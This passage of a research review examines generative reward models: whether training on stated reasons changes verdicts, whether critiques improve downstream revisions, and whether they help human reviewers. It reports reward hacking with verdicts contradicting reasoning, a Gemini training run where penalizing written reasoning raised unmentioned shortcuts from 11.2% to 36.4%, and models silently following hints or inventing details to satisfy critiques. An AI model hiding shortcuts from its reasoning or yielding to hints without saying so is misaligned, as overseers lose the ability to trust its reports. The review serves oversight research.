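The reward model from *EnGRICH* produced the best policy on all three benchmarks in the paper's tests. A policy trained with the Qwen team's method did slightly worse than one trained with outcome-only rewards, contrary to the Qwen team's result. The smaller amount of data may again be responsible.

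### Rewarding the reasons alone

When Wang, Liu and colleagues also dropped the verdict from the reward, the reward model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. They call this reward hacking, but a simpler description is that the verdict no longer affected the reward, so nothing in training kept it consistent with the reasoning.

This result matters for reading the reasons as an explanation, because the model could list the faults of answer B and then choose B, even though its reasons were already in its input. Multiplying the two scores solves the practical problem by requiring both good reasons and a correct verdict. But correct reasons and correct verdicts normally agree anyway, so their agreement after this training doesn't show that the model used the reasons to choose.

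R-Align's results leave the same question open. On PPE-Preference, the two versions of the 14-billion-parameter model were equally accurate, at 65.7%, but the share of correct verdicts that came with the decisive reason rose from 54% to 73%. The model may have started choosing on better grounds without becoming more accurate, or it may have learned which reasons to write without changing how it chooses. The score can't distinguish these possibilities because it only compares written reasons with a reference.

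DeCert is the only one of the five methods that separately scores whether the verdict follows from the stated reasons, but this score is also a check on the text. In its most relevant experiment, which used edited answers, training reduced the share of cases in which the judge repeated an outdated claim from 34.0% to 11.1% for Llama and from 30.5% to 7.3% for Qwen. The reasons therefore track the answers more closely after training. But the experiment compares the trained models only with their starting models, so we can't tell how much of the improvement outcome-only training would have produced. It also doesn't test whether the verdict tracks the reasons.

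### Rewarding dependence on the reasoning

A more direct approach is to reward the model for relying on the reasoning it writes. Two studies from 2026 tried this, both with policies rather than reward models.

In *Why2Speak* (August 2026), Qwen3-8B reads a group conversation, reasons, and decides whether to speak or stay silent. One version of its training rewards only correct decisions. The other also gives a correct decision a 30% bonus if the model would have decided differently with its reasoning cut off partway.

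The bonus didn't work. Decision quality, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.536 before training, 0.520 with the plain reward and 0.549 with the bonus, but repeated runs with the same reward differed by more than these scores do. The dependence that the bonus targeted did not increase either. Cutting off the reasoning changed decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more of them, so much of the effect came from disturbing the format. This likely explains why the bonus failed, since a model can receive it when its decisions depend on having some text in that position, whatever the text is about.

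The model's stated reasons became more accurate with training, without any sign that its decisions depended on them more. In its reasons, the model named the right type of problem in the conversation 37.8% of the time before training, 42.5% after training with the plain reward, and 47.4% after training with the bonus.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, changed the order of the reasoning instead of removing any of it. They trained Gemma-3-4B on logic puzzles and number games. For each correct solution, they shuffled the lines of the reasoning and measured how much less likely the original answer became:

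$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\tilde{s}_j)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, $s$ is the original reasoning, and $\tilde{s}_1$ to $\tilde{s}_M$ are shuffled versions of it. If $\ell$ is −0.1 for the original order and −0.7 and −0.9 for two shuffled orders, $F$ is −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7. Among correct solutions to the same problem, those with a higher $F$ receive a higher reward.

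The trained model solved 46.8% of problems of unfamiliar types, compared with 41.8% after outcome-only training. In the standard test with hints, it acknowledged the hint in 34.0% of cases where the hint changed its answer, compared with 20.2% for the starting model and 18.8% for the outcome-only model. Rewards based on cutting the reasoning short did much worse, at 4.8% and 10.7%, and shrank the average trace from about 1,900 tokens to fewer than 400. This supports *Why2Speak*'s explanation of how such rewards go wrong.

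The gain in acknowledgment came with a cost that Yu, Chen and colleagues report themselves. The model was more easily swayed by hints, with a sycophancy score of 0.218 against 0.106 for the starting model, and it refused unanswerable questions less often. If the sycophancy score is the share of answers that a hint changed, a rough calculation gives the rate of silent influence:

$$0.218 \times (1 - 0.340) \approx 0.14 \qquad 0.106 \times (1 - 0.202) \approx 0.08$$

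On that reading, the trained model acknowledged a larger share of the hints it followed than the starting model did, but it also more often followed hints without mentioning them, so an auditor would want both numbers.

A frozen copy of the starting model calculates $F$, so a high value means that the order of the text affects the starting model. The trained model may rely on its text more or less than the starting model does. The score would also favor judges that write step-by-step calculations, which shuffling usually ruins, over judges that list separate faults, which read much the same in any order. A reward model trained this way might therefore learn to avoid plain lists of reasons, even when its verdict depends on them.

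### What the Gemini 4 Argon error suggests

All of these methods put pressure on what a model writes, which can make the text less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites the case to explain why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

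The same thing could happen to a reward model. Suppose one prefers longer answers, and in a given pair the longer answer is also the better one. R-Align's reward gives 0 to "A is longer" and 1 to the reference reason, whatever led to the choice. If length led to the choice, training discourages the true explanation. A developer who later found no mention of length in the traces could not conclude that the model had stopped preferring longer answers.

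However, the penalty in Google's run gave the model a reason to leave something out, while these methods mostly reward a reward model for including something. To name the real error in an answer, the model has to find it, and once it has written the error down, its verdict can draw on it. The methods could therefore change how a reward model judges as well as how it explains itself. Wang, Wang and colleagues and *EnGRICH* also score the critique, not all the reasoning that may come before it. A developer whose model writes a private trace first could reward only the critique, which would reduce the pressure on the trace. Some pressure might remain, since the same model writes both.

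Label-swapping experiments before and after training would help show whether training on reasons removes a bias or only hides it. The labels should change fewer verdicts if the bias is removed, but as many as before if it is only hidden, with the reasons mentioning the labels less. The results on answer order in *Judging the Justification* come closest to such a test, because order is an irrelevant feature that can sway a verdict. On HelpSteer3, the Qwen model gave the same verdict in both orders 67.9% of the time before training and 81.4% after it, and the Llama model went from 61.2% to 74.2%. The researchers had not trained either model to be consistent across orders. This change in verdicts is better evidence than any improvement in the wording of the reasons, but it concerns only one bias and lacks an outcome-only control for the same measure.

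## Does the critique improve a downstream model's work?

When a policy reads a critique and revises its answer, the new answer may be better because the policy got a second attempt, because the critique revealed part of the answer, or because the critique correctly identified a fault. Only a correct diagnosis shows that the reward model's reasons were useful, but many studies measure the total improvement and attribute all of it to the critique.

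### One revision guided by Agent-RRM

*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* introduces Agent-RRM, a reward model for agents that search the web, run code and open files. Without needing the correct answer, it reads the record of an agent's work and writes a reasoning trace, a critique, and a score between 0 and 1. The agent sees only the critique. The developers built both the agent and Agent-RRM from Qwen3-8B.

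The simplest test leaves the agent untrained. It answers a question $q$ with a first output $o^{(1)}$, Agent-RRM writes a critique $c$, and the agent tries again with all three in its prompt:

$$o^{(2)} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q, o^{(1)}, c)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, which generates the second output from the question, its first output and the critique. The second output always replaces the first, even if it is worse. On 103 text-only tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for AI assistants, the agent's score rose from 21.4% to 25.2%, or from 22 tasks to 26. Scores also rose on the other 11 benchmarks, by 0.3 to 10.9 percentage points.

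The paper doesn't report results for revision without a critique. In the closest comparison, the untrained agent made three independent attempts at each GAIA task, and at least one attempt was correct on 25 tasks (24.3%). One critique-guided revision therefore did about as well as three fresh attempts with a perfect judge to choose among them. But even without a critique, a revision has an advantage over a fresh attempt, because the agent can see what its earlier searches found.

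The gains can arise in different ways, as two printed examples show. In one, the agent had to look up the force of the 1908 Tunguska explosion in *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and name a US nuclear test of the same yield. It guessed 5 megatons from search results and answered "Cannikin". The critique pointed out that it had never opened the *Britannica* page. On its second attempt, the agent opened the page, found a figure of 15 megatons, and correctly answered "Bravo". The critique's diagnosis seems useful, but the critique also listed Castle Bravo among the tests the agent should have checked.

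The other example is a grade-school problem about four painters who each work three eighths of a day for three weeks. The agent correctly calculated that each painter worked 189 hours, but then wrongly divided by four. The critique did not mention this error, only that the agent's first piece of code lacked a print statement. The agent still got the problem right on its second attempt. This is better evidence for the value of trying again than for the value of the critique, though the paper presents it as a success for the critique.

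### Training an agent on its own revisions

The developers also used Agent-RRM to train the agent. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 56,000 successful records from a stronger model, then applied reinforcement learning with different rewards. One version of the agent earned rewards only for correct final answers. Another also earned 0.3 times Agent-RRM's score. A version called Reagent-U used the critiques as well:

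1. The agent makes $G$ attempts at a question (eight in the published settings).
2. Agent-RRM critiques each attempt, and the agent revises it, which gives $2G$ outputs.
3. Each output earns a reward for correctness plus 0.3 times its score from Agent-RRM.
4. GRPO calculates each output's advantage $A$ over the whole pool of $2G$ outputs.

Training then maximizes

$$J = \frac{1}{2G}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left[\min\left(\rho_i^{(k)} A_i^{(k)},\ \text{clip}(\rho_i^{(k)}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i^{(k)}\right) - \beta D_i^{(k)}\right]$$

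where $k$ is 1 for first attempts and 2 for revisions. The ratio $\rho$ compares an output's current probability with its probability when the agent generated it. Clipping this ratio keeps each update small, and $D$ penalizes drift from a reference model.

Pooling attempts and revisions matters most when every first attempt fails. Suppose each output's reward is 0.3 times its score, plus 1 if its answer is correct. Two wrong attempts each score 0.4. One revision is correct and scores 0.8, while the other is wrong and scores 0.4. The correct revision then gets a reward of 1.24, and the other three outputs get 0.12 each. If GRPO graded the first attempts separately, both would have an advantage of zero and the agent would learn nothing from them. In the pool, each wrong output has an advantage of about −0.58, and the correct revision has one of about 1.73.

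Training makes Reagent-U more likely to produce good revisions when a critique is in the prompt. The model receives no critiques when deployed, so the benefit has to carry over to prompts without one. The table gives results on GAIA, two web search benchmarks (WebWalkerQA and xbench), one benchmark of multi-step questions (Bamboogle) and one of competition mathematics (AIME).

| Agent | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | xbench | Bamboogle | AIME 2024 |
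|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.4 | 29.0 | 9.0 | 53.6 | 46.7 |
| Untrained, one guided revision | 25.2 | 35.5 | 15.0 | 61.6 | 56.7 |
| Trained on correctness | 34.0 | 43.5 | 32.0 | 61.6 | 50.0 |
| Trained on correctness and scores | 36.9 | 45.3 | 41.0 | 72.8 | 53.3 |
| Reagent-U | 43.7 | 46.2 | 43.0 | 76.8 | 60.0 |

Averaged over the 12 benchmarks, adding scores raised results by about 3.6 points, and adding critiques raised them by another 2.2. Critiques helped on ten benchmarks, made no difference on one, and slightly lowered the result on one. Their largest gain was on GAIA, where the downstream model solved three more tasks with scores and another seven when critiques were added.

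Reagent-U also learned from twice as many outputs per question as the agent trained on scores alone, and it practiced revising. A fair control would have the agent revise its attempts without critiques and pool the results the same way. Without that control, it isn't clear how much of the extra 2.2 points came from the content of the critiques.

The experiments don't test the reasoning trace. Besides comparing the agents, the developers varied only the weight on Agent-RRM's score, which worked best between 0.2 and 0.4. To learn whether the trace matters, they would need to train a version of Agent-RRM that writes the critique and score without a reasoning trace.

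### Critiques that lower scores

In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared critiques from two seven-billion-parameter judges, their own model of the same name and another group's RISE-Judge. Three small policies answered chat questions, then revised their answers after receiving a critique from one of the judges. Critiques from CompassJudger-2 raised every policy's score on all three benchmarks, while those from RISE-Judge lowered the score in six of the nine comparisons.

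| Policy | Original answers | With RISE-Judge's critiques | With CompassJudger-2's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.35 | 35.52 | 38.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.34 | 48.16 | 52.30 |
| InternLM3-8B | 58.57 | 56.92 | 59.54 |

These are averages over the three benchmarks. The policies got a second attempt with both judges, so the gap of roughly three to four points between the last two columns must come from the text of the critiques. CompassJudger-2's critiques may have contained better answers as well as better diagnoses. When it answered the questions itself, CompassJudger-2 scored 53.5 on Arena-Hard, one of the three benchmarks, compared with 36.0 for RISE-Judge and 51.2 for Qwen2.5-7B after reading CompassJudger-2's critiques.

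These judges had similar accuracy on RewardBench, 91.0% against 88.2%, but differed much more on the harder pairs in JudgeBench, 63.1% against 40.5%. This is only one pair of judges, but it suggests that judges with similar accuracy on easy pairs can differ greatly in how useful their critiques are.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, set a more demanding test in a benchmark called JETTS. A policy wrote one answer and revised it up to nine times, with a new critique each time, and the judge then picked the best version. The researchers compared the result with the policy's single most likely answer, and with the judge's pick from ten answers written independently. The second comparison asks whether critiques are a better use of ten attempts than simply starting again and choosing. Their measure takes the less favorable of the two ratios:

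$$\delta = \min\left(\frac{p_{\text{refined}}}{p_{\text{reranked}}},\ \frac{p_{\text{refined}}}{p_{\text{single}}}\right)$$

If a single answer scores 60%, refinement 62%, and the pick from ten independent answers 65%, $\delta$ is 62/65, or 0.95. Refinement improves on the single answer, but by less than picking from ten does.

The six judges that could write critiques all averaged below 1, with scores from 0.941 to 0.996 across tasks in mathematics, code and instruction following. Judges that are good at choosing are at a disadvantage, because the measure scores each judge against its own choices. SFR-Judge 70B was the best of the six at picking from ten answers but scored only 0.951. Answers drawn at random from the revisions were about as good as the originals, so the low scores don't mean that critiques usually made answers worse.

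The revisions mostly stayed close to the first answer and rarely reached a much better solution. For Llama-3.1-8B, the policy that revised most, the judges picked the original answer most often. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 revisions and found two recurring faults in the critiques. Some praised wrong answers for being easy to follow, and others faulted correct answers over small points of style, which could lead the policy to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The judges date from 2024 and none had the long reasoning training of later reward models, so the results are better evidence that this comparison is needed than of what current critics can do.

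### Revising with and without a critique

The most direct control for a second attempt is to have the same model revise the same answer without feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) uses this control to test feedback of the kind users give. A large model fixed 95.6% of planted faults with feedback and 86.3% without it, while a small model fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without. For naturally occurring problems, the rates with and without feedback were 89% and 70% for the large model, and 53% and 26% for the small one.

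Most of the large model's success therefore came from revision itself rather than from the feedback. These figures are also somewhat favorable to feedback, because the grader checked whether the revision solved the problem that the feedback described, so a model that read the feedback knew what the grader would look for.

The smaller model gained more from feedback here, whereas Kim and colleagues found that larger models improved more after reading the same critique. The two results may be compatible because, when comparing model sizes, Kim and colleagues measured the total improvement from the first answer to the revision, including anything a larger model would have fixed without the critique.

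Kim and colleagues did include a control without critiques in another experiment, and it is the best test of whether the content of a critique matters. Qwen3-8B revised its answers to writing tasks, with an average starting score of 72.33 out of 100. The first answers, the instructions for revising and the grader stayed the same, and only the feedback changed:

| Feedback | Improvement |
|---|---|
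| None | +0.97 |
| Generic critique | +1.01 |
| Critique of a different answer | +0.55 |
| Critique of this answer | +2.78 |

About a third of the gain came from making a second attempt. The rest depended on the critique matching the answer, since a generic critique added almost nothing and a well-written critique of a different answer did worse than no critique. In the same test, an untrained critic with 120 billion parameters produced a gain of 1.49, only about half a point more than no critique. Without the no-critique control, the full 1.49 would have seemed to come from the critic.

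An easy benchmark can hide the effect of a critique's content. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) describes a similar test in training, where three models were trained on relevant, unrelated or generic critiques and everything else was identical. On grade-school mathematics, the three models scored between 85.5% and 85.7%. The starting model had already scored 85.3%, so there was no room for relevant critiques to help.

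In all of these comparisons, the critique may have helped by hinting at the answer. A critique that matches the model's answer may improve it by explaining a fault or by supplying a better sentence to copy. For tasks with a single correct answer, researchers can limit what the feedback reveals. GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote the critiques used to train Agent-RRM, was instructed not to give the answer or hint at it, but this doesn't guarantee that the critiques contain no hints.

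Two studies have stricter designs. *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (2026) limits what each level of hint may reveal. A low-level hint can describe inputs that make the program fail but not locate the fault, and a higher-level hint can locate the fault but not suggest a repair. The system checks each hint and rejects any that reveals too much. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) separates a critique from the answer in training. Its conditions include a critique with the reference answer removed, the reference answer without a critique, and a generic instruction to check and redo the reasoning. The critic also deletes any comment that contains the reference answer, unless the student's solution already includes it.

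Even these controls can't remove every hint. If a question has only two possible answers, learning that one is wrong reveals that the other is right. On such questions, a reward model's verdict could produce the whole gain without any explanation.

### One set of revisions, two graders

Measuring a critique's effect also requires a reliable grader. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes an auditor that criticizes a model's reasoning without knowing the correct answer.

 

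Chang and Geng tested five models on causal reasoning problems, such as whether a correlation supports a claim about cause. Each model answered, read the auditor's critique and revised its answer. GPT-4o and the stronger GPT-5.2 then graded the same answers and revisions. The table shows how many right answers became wrong after the critique for every wrong answer that became right, so a number above 1 means that accuracy fell.

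| Model revising | Graded by GPT-4o | Graded by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 1.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 1.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | 1.18 | 2.14 |

Critique helped four of the five models when GPT-4o graded the answers, but only Llama when GPT-5.2 graded them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the change of grader turned a net gain of 30 correct answers into a net loss of 11.

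The share of right answers that Claude abandoned rose from 17.1% under GPT-4o to 33.3% under GPT-5.2, and this seems to be mainly because GPT-5.2 counted fewer of Claude's first answers as right. Chang and Geng instead conclude that the stronger grader exposed Claude's tendency to give in to criticism. Combining their ratios with the net effects gives about 59 corrected answers and 29 spoiled ones under GPT-4o, and about 20 corrected and 31 spoiled under GPT-5.2. The number of spoiled answers was therefore nearly the same under both graders, but GPT-5.2 accepted far fewer corrections.

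Disagreement between two graders shows that a study with a single model as grader can get even the direction of the effect wrong. The stronger model is more likely to be correct, but the disagreement alone doesn't settle which one is. Fixed answers, program tests or human graders would make the results easier to trust. For example, Kim and colleagues had people compare the original policy's answers to 50 writing prompts with those it gave after training with their critic. The majority preferred the trained policy's answer on 42 prompts and the original policy's on three.

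### Accurate, complete and constructive critiques

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a critique useful by adding faults to good critiques. Trained experts had critiqued model-written descriptions of videos, and each critique had to lead a model to a correct description. The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to introduce one kind of fault at a time. If the original critique was "the man is wearing black, not white", the inaccurate version changed black to blue, and the unconstructive version said only that the man was not wearing white. An incomplete version left out a necessary correction.

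They then trained a video model on each set. The caption score measures how closely the model's descriptions match the wording of expert ones, and the last column shows how often it picked the better of two captions.

| Critiques in the training data | Caption score | Better caption chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Expert critiques after a second check | 18.2 | 89.8% |
| Expert critiques before the second check | 14.8 | 73.1% |
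| Fix removed | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| Correction left out | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| Error introduced | 12.1 | 47.1% |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 62.0% |

All three kinds of damage had a large effect. A model trained only on the corrected captions, without critiques or preference labels, had a caption score of 12.0, so inaccurate critiques did almost nothing to improve caption writing. They also left the model slightly worse than chance at choosing between captions.

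Accuracy seems to matter most, but the order is uncertain because one introduced error may do more damage than one missing correction. The study also did not test critiques that Gemini had rewritten without damaging them, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the rewriting itself. The researchers trained a model on the critiques, so the results don't directly measure how well a policy would revise an answer after reading one.

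The result for constructiveness complicates the attempt to exclude hints. "Black, not white" is more useful than "not white" because it contains the answer. That helps a developer who only wants a better caption, but a researcher who wants to know whether a model can use a diagnosis has to remove the correction and should expect a smaller gain.

### Critics trained on successful revisions

Most reward models don't learn to write critiques that help another model revise its work. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the critiques of earlier generative reward models, including that of Ankner and colleagues, as mainly a by-product of scoring. The paper instead trains a critic to comment on a program, which another model then rewrites. Tests in a sandbox show whether the new version works, and the result determines the critic's reward, so nobody has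 to write example critiques.

Later methods combine this reward with one for correct judgments. *RefCritic* reports that training a critic to imitate good critiques was not enough, and that rewarding it for both accurate judgments and successful revisions improved its analysis and made it more useful. *Critique-RL* (2025) also trains its critic through another model's revisions, and measures both the overall change in accuracy and how often a correct answer becomes wrong. In *ProCrit* (2026), which concerns sarcasm in posts with images, a frozen model revises its draft after reading the critic's feedback. To discourage generic or unnecessary advice, the critic earns the revision part of its reward only if the revision is verifiably better, and feedback with no visible effect counts as neutral.

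Training methods such as GRPO can reward a critic for the quality of the revision without giving it much credit for the benefit of a second attempt. They compare several critiques of the same answer, so if a second attempt alone would raise every revision's score by one point, that point disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. A critique can still earn a high reward by luck, if the revision succeeds for unrelated reasons. A critic that can solve the task could also earn high rewards by writing the solution into its critique.

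To test whether the choice of reward matters, Kim and colleagues trained three critics from Qwen3-8B with different rewards and used each to guide revisions in the writing test described above. Rewarding only the quality of the critique gave a gain of 1.90 points, and rewarding only the quality of the revision gave 2.11. Their own method, which judges the critique and revision together, gave the gain of 2.78. Subtracting the 0.97 points gained by revising without a critique leaves 0.93, 1.14 and 1.81, so the best critic added almost twice as much as the one trained only on critique quality.

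These differences shrank when the policy was trained on its successful revisions. It then scored 75.18, 75.63 and 75.96 without critiques in its prompt. The differences probably shrank because the training data included only revisions that a judge preferred to the original, which removed many of the failures caused by poor critiques. As with Reagent-U, no policy was trained on revisions written without critiques, so the value of critiques in training is less certain than their value when revising.

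The critic also worked better when it had trained with the policy that would use it. Kim and colleagues trained critics with three different models and used each critic to improve Qwen3-8B. The critic trained with Qwen3-8B itself raised the score by 3.63 points, while those trained with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B raised it by 2.75 and 2.29 points. Updating the critic as the policy improved brought the final score to 76.72. An accurate critique can therefore still be the wrong advice for a particular model, for example because it asks for a change the model can't make.

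### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

A good critique improves a policy's work only if the policy follows it. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models often don't fully incorporate external feedback. It rules out several explanations, including the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning. Changing how the model sampled its new answers helped only modestly, and the paper suggests training models to be more receptive to feedback.

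Chang and Geng similarly found that, on their causal problems, about half of the errors the auditor detected remained after revision. But the auditor sometimes misidentified the error. When it diagnosed a feedback loop, it was right only 14.5% of the time, compared with 86.1% for confounding, in which a third factor affects both the supposed cause and its effect. Some of the apparent resistance to correction may therefore be due to the auditor's mistakes.

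Policies can also accept critiques too readily. In another experiment, Chang and Geng gave models grade-school mathematics problems along with a confident but wrong suggestion from the user. Across about 6,000 trials, a polite auditor turned 88 right answers into wrong ones and a firm auditor 32, while the two corrected similar numbers of errors, 49 and 46. Chang and Geng attribute the difference to tone, but the polite critiques they print also repeat the user's wrong number. In one, the auditor approves a correct calculation of $9,500 and then asks whether the suggested $11,403 might point to a missing fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then invented a fee. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of politeness from the effect of hinting at a wrong answer.

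A firm tone did more harm on the causal problems, where it caused a 14.8-percentage-point increase in the share of right answers that GPT-3.5 abandoned, without increasing the share of wrong answers it corrected. Making critiques more forceful is therefore not a reliable way to overcome a model's resistance to them.

*ReCrit* (2026) trains the policy to tell the two situations apart. The policy answers a scientific question, receives feedback that randomly opposes its answer, supports it or is neutral, and then answers again. A reward based only on the final answer is the same whether the policy corrected a mistake or was right all along, and the same whether it abandoned a right answer or never found one. *ReCrit* rewards each of these four outcomes differently, so the policy can learn to correct its errors without learning to agree with all feedback.

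## Does the trace help human reviewers?

A person who reads a critique, like a policy that receives one, can act on it or ignore it. How much the critique helps depends on whether the person is checking the answer or the reward model. Most experiments with human readers have been about checking answers. They used critiques from models whose task was to criticize, not from trained reward models, so the results apply only indirectly to reasoning traces.

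### Finding flaws in summaries

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested whether model-written critiques help people find flaws. Paid labelers read a summary of some aspect of a passage and listed everything wrong with it. The summaries came from the model that wrote the critiques, from people doing an honest job, or from people who had deliberately included a hard-to-spot flaw. Half of the labelers worked alone, and the other half could also use the model's critiques.

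Labelers who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers working alone. They criticized 78% of the model's summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating was 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Many of the extra flaws were minor, but some were more serious.

Labelers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted, so their longer lists may include bad criticism that they simply accepted. The deliberately flawed summaries provide a check, because their writers had recorded the flaw. Labelers found that flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers also judged whether each criticism was valid, and the valid share hardly changed, at 71% with critiques and 73% without.

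The number of valid criticisms per summary therefore rose from 0.62 to 0.96, but the same figures imply that the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39. A developer who passes these lists to a policy would give it more real flaws to fix, but also more invalid criticisms.

### CriticGPT's real and invented bugs

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. For much of the training data, contractors planted a subtle bug in a piece of code and described it, then ranked critiques of the altered code. The human reviewers in the study were also contractors. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

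CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. In blind comparisons, other contractors preferred its critiques to human critiques more than 80% of the time when the bugs were planted and 63% of the time when they occurred naturally.

In one example, a function was supposed to open files only inside the directory "/safedir". The code checked whether a file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that a user could get around this with another directory whose path began the same way. In the same critique, CriticGPT exaggerated the problems with several harmless features. It also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did.

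To test whether a person could filter these out, the researchers gave contractors CriticGPT's critiques as drafts to edit. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added them. Their edited critiques were more complete than the ones they wrote alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's own. The edited critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's but more than the contractors' unaided ones.

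Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to unaided human ones about as often with editing (60.4% of the time) as without it (62.8%). McAleese and colleagues could make CriticGPT list more or fewer problems. Longer lists caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones, and the researchers did not know which balance would help reviewers most.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second contractor read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When second contractors rechecked answers first rated flawless without seeing critiques, 6% got similarly poor ratings. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so some of the difference may come from picking the right answers to recheck. Some may also come from critiques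 that persuaded people of problems that weren't serious.

### Choosing between two answers

Reward models usually compare two answers, a task where there is less evidence that critiques help people. Saunders and colleagues tried a comparison task before they settled on finding flaws. They used the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the standard and tested whether critiques brought one person closer to it. Critiques written by people helped significantly, but the gain from model-written critiques was small enough to be noise.

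McAleese and colleagues used a firmer standard, whether code passed its tests. They paired a passing and a failing solution to each of a set of hard programming problems, then gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the working one without running the code. An early critic the size of GPT-4 did not significantly help them. The researchers suspect the critic couldn't find the bugs, because they had sampled many solutions to get pairs hard enough to fool people but only one critique of each solution.

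The benefit from human-written critiques suggests that people do use good critiques when they compare answers, and neither result shows otherwise. Both critics are also old. But if critiques help a reviewer list flaws, that is poor evidence that they would help the same reviewer choose the better answer.

### Critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, asked whether people find it easier to judge a critique than to judge an answer. Their 32 participants had bachelor's degrees, and most had worked full time labeling data. They answered multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams at several levels:

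1. At the answer level, a person solves the question alone.
2. At the critique level, a person reads two solutions, assesses them and gives an answer.
3. At the next level, a person reads the two solutions and two critiques of them, then gives an answer.

In the first experiments, people wrote all the answers, critiques and judgments. Averaged over five exams, accuracy was 64.3% for people answering directly and 80.3% for people judging critiques. Part of that 16-point gain comes from extra work, since each final answer draws on about five attempts (two solutions, two critiques and one judgment). A majority vote among five independent answers scored 75.8%, which accounts for more than two thirds of the gain. A vote among critiques, with the same total effort as judging them, scored 78.8%. Judging critiques therefore beat voting on them by about one question per 64-question exam.

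The researchers then replaced the written solutions and critiques with the output of two Qwen2.5 models, and tested participants on mathematics and English exams that were hard for them. Working alone, participants got 43.8% of the mathematics questions and 34.4% of the English ones right.

| Model and exam | Model's answers | People judging the answers | People judging answers and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
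| 7B, GAOKAO mathematics | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| 72B, GAOKAO mathematics | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| 7B, TEM4 English | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| 72B, TEM4 English | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

People did better than the model whose answers they read in every row but the last, though in that row those who also saw critiques did slightly worse than the model. Wen and colleagues take these results as evidence that people can oversee a model that outperforms them. The difference between the last two columns is the effect of adding critiques. The percentages fit exams of 64 questions, so with critiques people answered two, one and five more questions correctly in the first three rows, and two fewer in the last. A further level of critique brought no consistent improvement.

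Even these small differences may not come from the content of the critiques. Each critique includes its own answer, so the people in the last column had seen four attempts by the model, while those in the column before it had seen only two. The researchers had also removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, so its attempts tend to disagree on the questions that remained. A person can use disagreement alone to decide where to look. For these experiments, Wen and colleagues don't report a vote among an equal number of the model's answers, and they had no group that saw four answers without critiques. The experiments in which people wrote everything suggest that extra attempts would explain much of the gain.

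People were also more confident when they had critiques to read. On the mathematics questions with the smaller model, their confidence rose from 2.6 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose by two questions.

### Anchoring on the model's opinion

People who see a model's opinion before forming their own may drift toward it, an effect known as anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labeled text on subjective questions, some of whom saw a language model's suggested labels. The suggestions did not save time, but they made people more confident, and people adopted them so often that the overall mix of labels moved toward the model's. The model then scored much higher when tested against these labels than against labels from unassisted people.

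The experiment used bare labels, not critiques, but it shows developers of reward models that if reviewers see the model's verdict before giving their own, their agreement is weak evidence that the model was right.

A critique may influence reviewers' ratings even when its verdict is hidden. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026), four people rated a machine learning paper after reading a critique by ChatGPT-5.1 that included no score. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The researchers suggest that a detailed list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored all four people near the borderline.

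That is only one possible explanation. The study covered a single paper and had no group that rated it without the critique. The original reviewers also heard from the paper's authors before settling on their scores, while the four newcomers did not. Two newcomers consulted the paper itself, and the other two relied on the critique. People who share one source of information will tend to agree whether or not the source biases them. The study is better evidence that critiques save effort, since all four found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, though one thought the resulting review was worse.

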